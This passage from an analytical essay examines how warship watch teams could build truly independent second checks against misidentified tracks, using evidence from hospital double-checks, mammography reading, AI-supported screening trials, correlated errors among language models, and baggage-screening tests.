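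There is even less evidence for social loafing. A failure of forceful backup means that people did not challenge an error, whatever the reason. They may have checked less because others were checking, or they may have been busy with incoming drones, unsure of themselves, or convinced that the object was a missile. Nobody has published a comparison of how carefully these watchstanders checked tracks alone and in a team.

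The battle watch captain's delay looks more like diffusion of responsibility. Air Force Times describes word of possible friendly fire spreading for minutes while no orders came, and several people must have heard it. But confusion would look the same to an outside observer. An officer who isn't sure whether the missiles are going toward a jet or a drone may wait for a clearer report, especially if he fears a cease-fire will let a real missile through.

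Fatigue could also have contributed. Task & Purpose reports that "physiological and psychological factors" may have reduced the CIC team's ability to understand what was happening, and Business Insider mentions possible crew fatigue. Tiredness would probably make people miss the same difficult cues, so it could reduce the value of a larger team even if no one deferred to others. But the watch had just changed, so we would need to know how much the new team had slept before giving fatigue much weight.

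### Which causes the remedies address

A senior officer told reporters that the Navy had spent over $55 million correcting deficiencies in the Aegis system by December 2025. These corrections address the missing evidence and are the most direct remedy for a fault that reaches every console. The work was not finished, and another officer described the Navy as "on a path" to clearing its backlog of software problems across the fleet.

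The same officer said that the Navy had begun 15 training initiatives, led by its surface and mine warfare development center. They are meant to improve how watch teams perform, which is relevant to both the cruiser's weak proficiency and the failure of forceful backup. The published accounts do not describe the contents of the initiatives. Investigators wrote that the strike group's sailors had already been trained and certified in forceful backup, so more of the same training may not change much.

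Breaking Defense reports that the Navy also set up an Office of Warfighting Advantage to ensure that lessons from mishaps reach future training. Hakimzadeh recommended sending the investigation to dozens of units and commands. Both measures should help other crews recognize a similar situation, but neither is a direct way to alert an oncoming watch that its IFF is currently failing.

| Cause | Announced response | What the response leaves open |
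|---|---|---|
| Faults in IFF and other Aegis functions | Over $55 million in corrections | Work was still under way in December 2025 |
| Weak proficiency and forceful backup | 15 training initiatives | Sailors already held certification in forceful backup |
| Lessons not reaching other crews | Office of Warfighting Advantage; wide distribution of the investigation | Whether crews change what they do |
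| New watch unaware of the IFF fault | None named separately | The training initiatives may cover it |
| Cruiser and carrier seldom operating together | None named separately | Depends on ship schedules and refueling ships as well as training |

The problem in the last row is the hardest to fix with software or a course. U.S. Fleet Forces Command listed the lack of training between the cruiser and the rest of the group as a separate cause. A member of the strike group told investigators that two days together had left no chance to find out what did not work and try something else. Vice Admiral George Wikoff, the fleet commander who endorsed the investigation, accepted part of the blame for this. He wrote that he had failed to assess the total risk from the group's equipment problems and limited proficiency, and that an accurate assessment would have encouraged more questioning and better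 backup.

Hodges left his post in January 2025. Air Force Times and TWZ report that the Navy relieved him, while The Washington Times says he left after a standard two-year tour. The Navy took other disciplinary measures but declined to publish them. Replacing the captain may have been justified, since investigators called his decision to fire "neither reasonable nor prudent." But his successor would still have depended on the same IFF and reports from the carrier.

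## Arranging a second check that can catch what the first missed

A captain can change what each member of his watch team looks at, when they compare views, and who may stop a shot, although he can't repair faulty IFF software during a deployment. Few navies have published measurements of how well such changes work, but hospitals and breast-screening programs have counted the errors that a second person misses.

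### Five changes and the problem each one addresses

| Change | Loss of independence it addresses | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Give one operator a source outside the shared picture | Everyone relies on the same wrong information | The source may be out of date or slow to consult |
| Have that operator commit to an identity before seeing the label | Automation bias and early influence from colleagues | It takes time, and the operator lacks some useful context |
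| Divide tracks or questions among the operators | Loafing, and everyone looking in the same place | Fewer people can catch a mistake within each share |
| Record what each operator finds | Loafing | Operators may object needlessly to protect their scores |
| Name who may halt an engagement | Diffusion of responsibility and unvoiced doubts | Others may leave all the doubting to that person |

For the returning fighter labeled as a missile, Red Crown is the obvious person to have the separate source, since he already has the flight schedule and can talk to the pilots. Somebody has to keep his information current, because if commanders reassign the jets and nobody tells him, he will confidently rely on an outdated schedule and be misled.

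The console could show the second operator a track's position, speed and height but hide its identity label until he enters "friendly," "hostile" or "don't know." Without the third option, he would have to guess when unsure. He should also stay off the voice circuit on which the others are naming the track. The rest of the crew would still see the label, so hiding it from one person would have little effect on their work. But he still needs the schedule or the radio, because a sensor error could mislead him if he had only the radar data.

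If five operators split 40 tracks evenly, each has five times as long per track as he would if he checked all 40, which helps if they miss errors because they are rushed. But then only one person examines each track. Dividing the questions instead of the tracks avoids this. One operator asks whether a friendly aircraft is due, another whether the speed and height fit a missile, and a third whether the object is emitting a fighter's radar signals. Every hostile track then gets three different tests, and each operator knows that nobody else is doing his. The danger is that some question has nobody assigned to it, which may have happened with the helicopters over Iraq.

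A watch team could record each operator's results, as was planned for radiologists in Dutch breast screening. *Inter-observer variability in mammography screening*, from 2009, describes a planned system that would automatically document each radiologist's scores and use them to monitor performance. In the simulated chemical plant, expecting individual feedback was enough to restore people's checking. The team's records should count needless objections as well as missed errors, or an operator's safest course would be to object to everything.

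### Double checks in hospitals

Many hospitals require two nurses to check a medicine before giving it. ECRI's *Independent double checks worth the effort if used judiciously and properly* defines an independent double check as two people checking separately, without knowing each other's results. In its example, a pharmacist calculates a chemotherapy dose and prepares the syringe, and a nurse then recalculates the dose from the order before looking at the pharmacist's work. In a primed check, by contrast, the first nurse tells the second what she should find.

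Nurses mostly do primed checks, even where the rules require independent ones. Westbrook (2026), in *Outdated, overused and ineffective*, reports that her team watched 298 nurses give more than 5,100 doses in a children's hospital. Hospital policy required independent checks for nearly 70% of the doses. The nurses checked independently in about 1% of cases and shared information in 93%, and double-checked doses had no fewer errors than the others. Westbrook also cites two systematic reviews that found little or no reliable evidence that double-checking reduces errors, and a US intensive care unit that dropped mandatory double checks for high-risk medicines without an increase in errors or deaths.

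This is fairly good evidence against primed checks. It says almost nothing about independent ones, because there were so few of them to observe.

Westbrook's team therefore ran a randomized trial with 82 nurses from two children's hospitals, published in March 2026 as *Is independent double checking superior to single checking*. In each of 41 two-hour simulations, two nurses gave medicines with planted errors, sometimes checking alone and sometimes doing independent double checks. The last column of the table is calculated from the single-check rates, assuming that both nurses work as hard as they would alone and that one nurse's misses are unrelated to the other's.

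| Nurses | Errors found by one nurse | Errors found by two | Two nurses with unrelated misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 66.3% | 77.7% | 88.6% |
| Under five years' experience | 73.0% | 67.0% | 92.7% |
| More experienced | 63.2% | 82.5% | 86.5% |

Overall, the second nurse provided about half the gain that a fully independent one would have. Among experienced nurses, the gain was close to that of a fully independent check. The less experienced nurses did no better with a second check, and the small drop in their score could be due to chance.

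Loafing explains part of this. The less experienced nurses found 26% more errors when checking alone than when they were the first of two checkers. If that is a relative difference, the first checker found about 58% of errors, and the second caught about a fifth of the rest. Some of these nurses may have relaxed because a colleague would check after them, and the colleague then missed many of the same errors.

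Westbrook concludes that hospitals should stop requiring double checks for everything, and she has helped form a coalition to bring this about. Her article says that nurses working in pairs were 10% less likely to detect planted errors. That must refer to each nurse's own performance, because the pairs together found more. Her stronger argument is that independent checks took about five extra minutes per set of medicines, and nurses told her team they could not do them on a busy ward.

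Urgent work seems to weaken checks further. In *Medication errors during simulated paediatric resuscitations*, nurses could still have intercepted 29 errors at the double check, but all 29 reached the patient. In 14 cases, the nurses discussed the incorrect step without noticing the error. In the other 15, they apparently had not discussed that step.

The evidence from hospitals also shows that a record of a completed check is worth little. *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, a systematic review, warns that documentation does not mean that anyone checked independently or attentively. It lists interruptions, heavy workloads and the lack of a second nurse among the obstacles to double-checking. A combat information center under attack has at least the interruptions and the heavy workload.

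### Two readers for one mammogram

In English breast screening, two readers examine each mammogram and decide whether to recall the woman for more tests. If they disagree, a third reader or a group arbitrates. At some centers, the second reader can see the first reader's decision, and at others the software hides it.

*Optimising breast cancer screening reading* (Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2021) used records of 1.1 million women to compare second readings made with and without knowledge of the first reader's decision. Among women attending for the first time, second readers recalled 74.7% of those the first reader had recalled when they could see that decision, and 69.8% when they could not. They recalled about 2.3% of the women the first reader had not recalled, whether or not they could see the decision.

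So the second readers seem to have copied some alarms, but there was no sign that a colleague's silence reassured them. This is mildly encouraging if a second operator needs to catch a missile that everyone else has overlooked. But a second operator may be less likely to correct a fighter mislabeled as a missile, because the first person's mistake is itself an alarm that the second might copy.

Centers that hid the first reader's decision from the second reader recalled slightly fewer women (3.96% instead of 4.16%), and a somewhat larger share of the recalled women had cancer. The number of cancers found did not clearly differ. Cooper and colleagues did not assign centers at random. First readers at the centers that hid the decision also recalled fewer women, even though first readers have no earlier decision to copy, so some of the difference comes from the centers themselves.

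Their figures also show that blind reading does not make two readers fully independent. Among the women whose second reader was blind, doctors diagnosed 4,123 cancers at screening or within the next three years. The first reader had flagged about 74% of them and the second about 78%. If the readers' misses had been unrelated, the two together would have missed fewer than 6%. Screening actually missed about 19%. Arbitrators may have overruled a few correct recalls, but most of the gap probably comes from cancers that were very hard to see or had not yet grown. Two operators who assess a track from the same display without conferring would face the same limit.

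The effect of blinding also depends on how a program handles disagreements between readers. Cooper and colleagues describe a study by Klompenhouwer and colleagues of a Dutch program that recalled a woman if either reader wanted to. Readers who couldn't see each other's decisions found 83% of cancers, compared with 76% for readers who could. Blinding also raised the share of women recalled without having cancer from 2.2% to 2.6%. It produced more disagreements, and the Dutch program recalled the woman every time, while the English arbitrators could reject weaker recommendations for recall.

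### What a crew with seconds to spare can borrow

Neither field's procedures fit air defense as they stand. Taking five more minutes to check a medicine only adds expense, and a mammogram can wait for a third opinion, but a Patriot operator has about 15 seconds to decide. A false objection can also do more harm in air defense. A woman recalled unnecessarily has a frightening few days and perhaps a biopsy, but a ship's crew that holds fire on a real missile may lose the ship.

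Nurses also have better evidence than most watchstanders. The second nurse can read the order and the vial herself, so she has nearly all the information the first nurse had. She still can't catch a plausible mistake in the doctor's order, which is equivalent to a bad label in the watchstanders' shared picture.

Naval crews can also avoid telling the checker the answer, because asking "What do you hold on this track?" takes no longer than asking "Confirm hostile?" Red Crown can do some of the checking early by comparing unknown tracks with the flight schedule as they appear, perhaps minutes before anyone calls one hostile, so his answer is ready when the captain wants it. Nobody has measured whether naval crews gain as much from withholding the answer as the experienced nurses did. The nurses' results are a reason to be especially careful about relying on two junior operators to check each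 other.

### Using an AI model as the separate checker

An AI model could look up a flight schedule, examine raw radar returns and give an answer in about a second, which would remove the delay. It doesn't get tired or assume that a colleague has already looked. Its ability to catch what the crew missed depends on its data and on how often it errs in the same cases as everyone else.

The best trials of AI in a checking role are in mammography. In the Swedish MASAI trial of about 106,000 women, an AI system scored each mammogram for cancer risk from 1 to 10. One radiologist read mammograms scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The AI also gave the radiologists decision support. In the comparison group, two radiologists read each mammogram without AI. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers and colleagues, 2026) reports the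 final results.

The main measure was the rate of interval cancers, which are diagnosed between one screening and the next. It was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, according to HealthDay's *AI supported mammography screening noninferior to double reading for interval cancer rate* (2026). This showed that AI support was not meaningfully worse. The 12% reduction was not statistically significant, as an expert panel notes in *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*. Screening detected 80.5% of cancers with AI and 73.8% without it, with the same rate of false alarms. AI also reduced radiologists' reading by 44%.

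MASAI's result is impressive for a design that replaced most second readers, but the trial did not test whether the AI and the radiologist made separate judgments, because the radiologist could see the AI's output. An earlier trial, ScreenTrustCAD, came closer to a blind check. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes how two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's result. If the AI's score passed a set threshold, the case went to a group discussion even if neither radiologist had flagged it. This arrangement did better than conventional reading. An air defense crew could copy it by withholding the model's output until the operators have committed to their judgments, then flagging only the tracks where its output differs from theirs.

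A model can become more accurate without becoming a better second checker. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* compares an old and a new version of one mammography system. The new version gave its highest risk score to 93.5% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, up from 87.1%. For interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings after a negative result, the figure was 44.5%, compared with 45.0% for the old version. The upgrade made the system better at finding cancers the radiologists were already finding. Both versions flagged nearly half of the interval cancers, so the images of those cancers contained information a second checker could use.

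Using a second AI model to check the first raises the same problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often language models give the same wrong answer to multiple-choice questions. On one set of about 14,000 questions and 71 models, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the three wrong answers at random. On another set, with 349 models and usually ten possible answers, two models that were both wrong agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance.

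Buying the second model from a different company helps a little. In the larger set of models, sharing a developer raised agreement on errors by about seven percentage points, and sharing an underlying architecture by about eight. Models that shared neither still agreed far more often than chance would predict. More accurate models agreed more on their mistakes, even when they came from different companies. Kim and colleagues cite separate work by Goel and colleagues that found the same pattern.

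These figures count only questions that both models got wrong, so they do not give the chance that a second model misses what the first missed. When two models give different wrong answers, their disagreement at least alerts the user. When the only choices are "friendly" and "hostile", two wrong models must give the same answer, and the user gets no warning. Some of the measured agreement could also come from faulty answer keys, since good models would agree on a right answer that the key marks as wrong.

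Still, another test by Kim and colleagues is close to what an AI checker would do. They used one model's answers to grade other models. This method overrated models less accurate than the grader, because any mistake they shared with it counted as correct. The models in the study are now well behind the best available. Newer models make fewer mistakes, but if the trend with accuracy has continued, they share a larger proportion of the mistakes they still make.

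Language models answering exam questions differ greatly from software that classifies radar tracks, so these percentages should not be used in calculations for a ship. A commander considering an AI checker can find out what data it receives. If it receives the same fused track and IFF replies as everyone else, it adds no more independence than a sixth viewer of the same display. It could be a real second check if it receives the flight schedule, the pilots' radio calls and the raw returns, without the label. Installing the same model on every ship would also expose the whole fleet to a new common-cause error.

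### What each extra objector costs

Every person who can stop an engagement will sometimes stop one that was right. Suppose that each operator wrongly objects to 5% of correct engagements and that these objections are unrelated. If any one of *n* operators can stop the firing, the share of correct engagements stopped is

1 − 0.95ⁿ

If each operator has a 5% chance of objecting, independently of the others, the chance that at least one objects is 9.75% with two operators and 22.6% with five. If the same odd radar return alarms several people at once, their objections overlap and the figure for five is lower, but it can't fall below 5%.

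The table compares several rules, using the earlier example of a display that hides 30% of errors from viewers who each miss 30% of the rest. Red Crown has a schedule that could expose every error, but he also misses 30% of them. Each person takes between 2 and 12 seconds to answer, with all times equally likely, and the captain waits until enough people have cleared the shot.

| Who can stop the engagement | Wrong labels still engaged | Correct engagements stopped | Average wait to clear a shot |
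|---|---|---|---|
| One viewer | 51% | 5% | 7 seconds |
| Either of two viewers | 36.3% | 9.75% | 8.7 seconds |
| Any of five viewers | 30.2% | 22.6% | 10.3 seconds |
| A majority of five viewers | 41.4% | 0.1% | About 7 seconds |
| Red Crown alone, using the schedule | 30% | 5% | 7 seconds |
| Red Crown or one viewer | 15.3% | 9.75% | 8.7 seconds |

Red Crown alone prevents as many wrongful engagements as five viewers with a veto each, and he stops less than a quarter as many correct ones. Adding one ordinary viewer halves the remaining wrongful engagements. The majority rule almost never stops a correct engagement, but it lets through more wrong labels than two viewers would.

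These results depend on how good Red Crown's source is. If the schedule exposed only half of the hidden errors, he alone would let through 40.5% of wrong labels. Five viewers would let through fewer, but many correct engagements would be lost.

Whether a check is worth the correct engagements it stops depends on how often hostile labels are wrong. Going from three viewers with a veto to five prevents fewer than two more wrongful engagements per 100 wrong labels, but stops about eight more correct engagements per 100 correct labels. If the two mistakes are equally bad, adding the two viewers is worthwhile only if wrong hostile labels outnumber correct ones by nearly five to one. Giving Red Crown a veto is better than having no check once about one hostile label in 15 is wrong.

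Many combat situations will fall below even that. If ten of every 1,000 hostile labels are wrong, any-one-of-five would prevent seven wrongful engagements and stop about 224 correct ones, while Red Crown would prevent the same seven and stop about 50. No captain would accept either check if an objection automatically cancelled the engagement.

An objection should therefore start a short second look, as a disagreement between radiologists goes to arbitration. *Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening* reports that arbitration reduces unnecessary recalls with very little loss of detected cancers. On a ship, the second look might be a rehearsed routine of one new IFF challenge and one radio call to the pilots. If it correctly settled nine out of ten objections, whether justified or mistaken, then with Red Crown and one viewer the share of correct engagements stopped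 would fall from 9.75% to about 1%, and the share of wrong labels engaged would rise from 15.3% to about 24%.

The second look also needs a time limit. A missile flying at 540 knots covers nine nautical miles a minute. If the ship has to fire before it comes within five miles, a track at 20 miles leaves 100 seconds for checking, and a track at eight miles leaves 20 seconds. The captain should decide before the watch what to do if time runs out before the question is settled. He may choose to fire in wartime, with missiles in the air, but to hold in peacetime, near an airline route.

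The crew also needs to know who can call for this pause. It seems best to let one named person, or a named substitute, order a hold on firing for a fixed number of seconds without asking permission, using a phrase everyone recognizes. A junior operator with doubts can then take them to that person instead of a busy captain. He only has to justify a delay of a few seconds, which is easier than insisting that his seniors are wrong. The named person can still dismiss a good warning, so an operator who has direct evidence, such as a pilot's voice on the radio, should be able to call the hold himself.

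### Testing the arrangement with planted errors

Many airports already test their baggage screeners with threat image projection, which adds a pre-recorded X-ray image of a weapon to the image of a real bag (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022, *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*). Without it, screeners would hardly ever see a bomb or gun, because these are so rare in passengers' bags. Many countries require the system, and airports also use the results to find screeners who miss too many threats.

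Airports can do this during normal work because a wrong alarm usually leads only to a search of the bag. On a live warship, the crew could fire a missile at a false track. Worse, a crew that expects tests could dismiss a real missile as a test. Assessors should use a shore trainer, or a ship in a safe place with its launchers disabled, and should have a signal that ends the exercise at once.

The planted faults should differ in where the contrary evidence can be found.

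| Planted situation | What could expose the error |
|---|---|
| A fighter labeled as a missile, with its IFF and radar data intact | A new IFF challenge or the raw radar return |
| The same, with IFF replies missing from every console | The flight schedule or a pilot's radio call |
| A correct track whose height someone reads out wrongly | The display itself |
| A missile that the software has not flagged | The raw radar return or a lookout |
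| A missile with a correct label | Nothing, since any objection is a false one |

The second row is the most important for judging whether the crew has a separate check, because a test using only errors visible on the display would make a crew of five viewers look better than it is. The last row is needed to estimate the harm objections cause. *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage* explains that a screener's decision can have four outcomes, and that a screener who stopped every bag would catch every bomb. Correct missile tracks should greatly outnumber the planted errors, or the crew will learn to doubt every label, which it would never do at sea.

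The planted tracks also have to look real. Riz à Porta and colleagues found that some projected weapons had visible flaws or appeared in implausible places, which could make the system less effective. Similarly, a false track that appears from nowhere or flies too smoothly would test whether the crew can spot an exercise.

To find out what the crew adds, assessors can copy the nurses' trial and have the same people work alone and together, in random order, on different sets of equally difficult errors. They should compare the crew's score with that of its best-informed member as well as with the average. If Red Crown alone catches 70% of the errors and the full crew catches 72%, the other four add very little, even if their low individual scores make the crew look much better than its average member.

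Each operator could have a button to press privately on doubting a track, so that assessors can score noticing separately from speaking up. Suppose that a crew faces 40 wrong labels, with these results:

| Stage | Number of the 40 errors |
|---|---|
| At least one operator pressed the button | 30 |
| Someone told the captain or called a hold | 18 |
| The crew stopped the engagement in time | 12 |

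The crew failed on 28 errors. Nobody noticed 10 of them, and another operator with a different source of information might help with those. In 12 cases somebody noticed but said nothing, and in 6 the warning came too late or had no effect. More viewers would not help with these 18 failures, which call for clearer authority to halt and more practice using it. The button may prompt people to look harder or decide sooner, so the crew should try some runs without it to see whether the final result changes.

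It also helps to record which checks people carried out, because a crew that skipped checks and scored badly needs different help from one that did them all and still missed the error. In *Opioid Room of Horrors*, a hospital simulation with planted hazards, participants typically completed only one of the seven items in a required double check.

One exercise with 40 planted errors is too small to show whether an arrangement works in general. The nurses' trial needed 640 chances to detect errors to establish a difference of 11 percentage points, so a navy would have to combine results from many crews. A single ship can find some gaps much faster. If IFF replies vanish from every console and nobody consults the flight schedule in five runs, the captain can tell without statistics that his crew lacks a second check for that fault.
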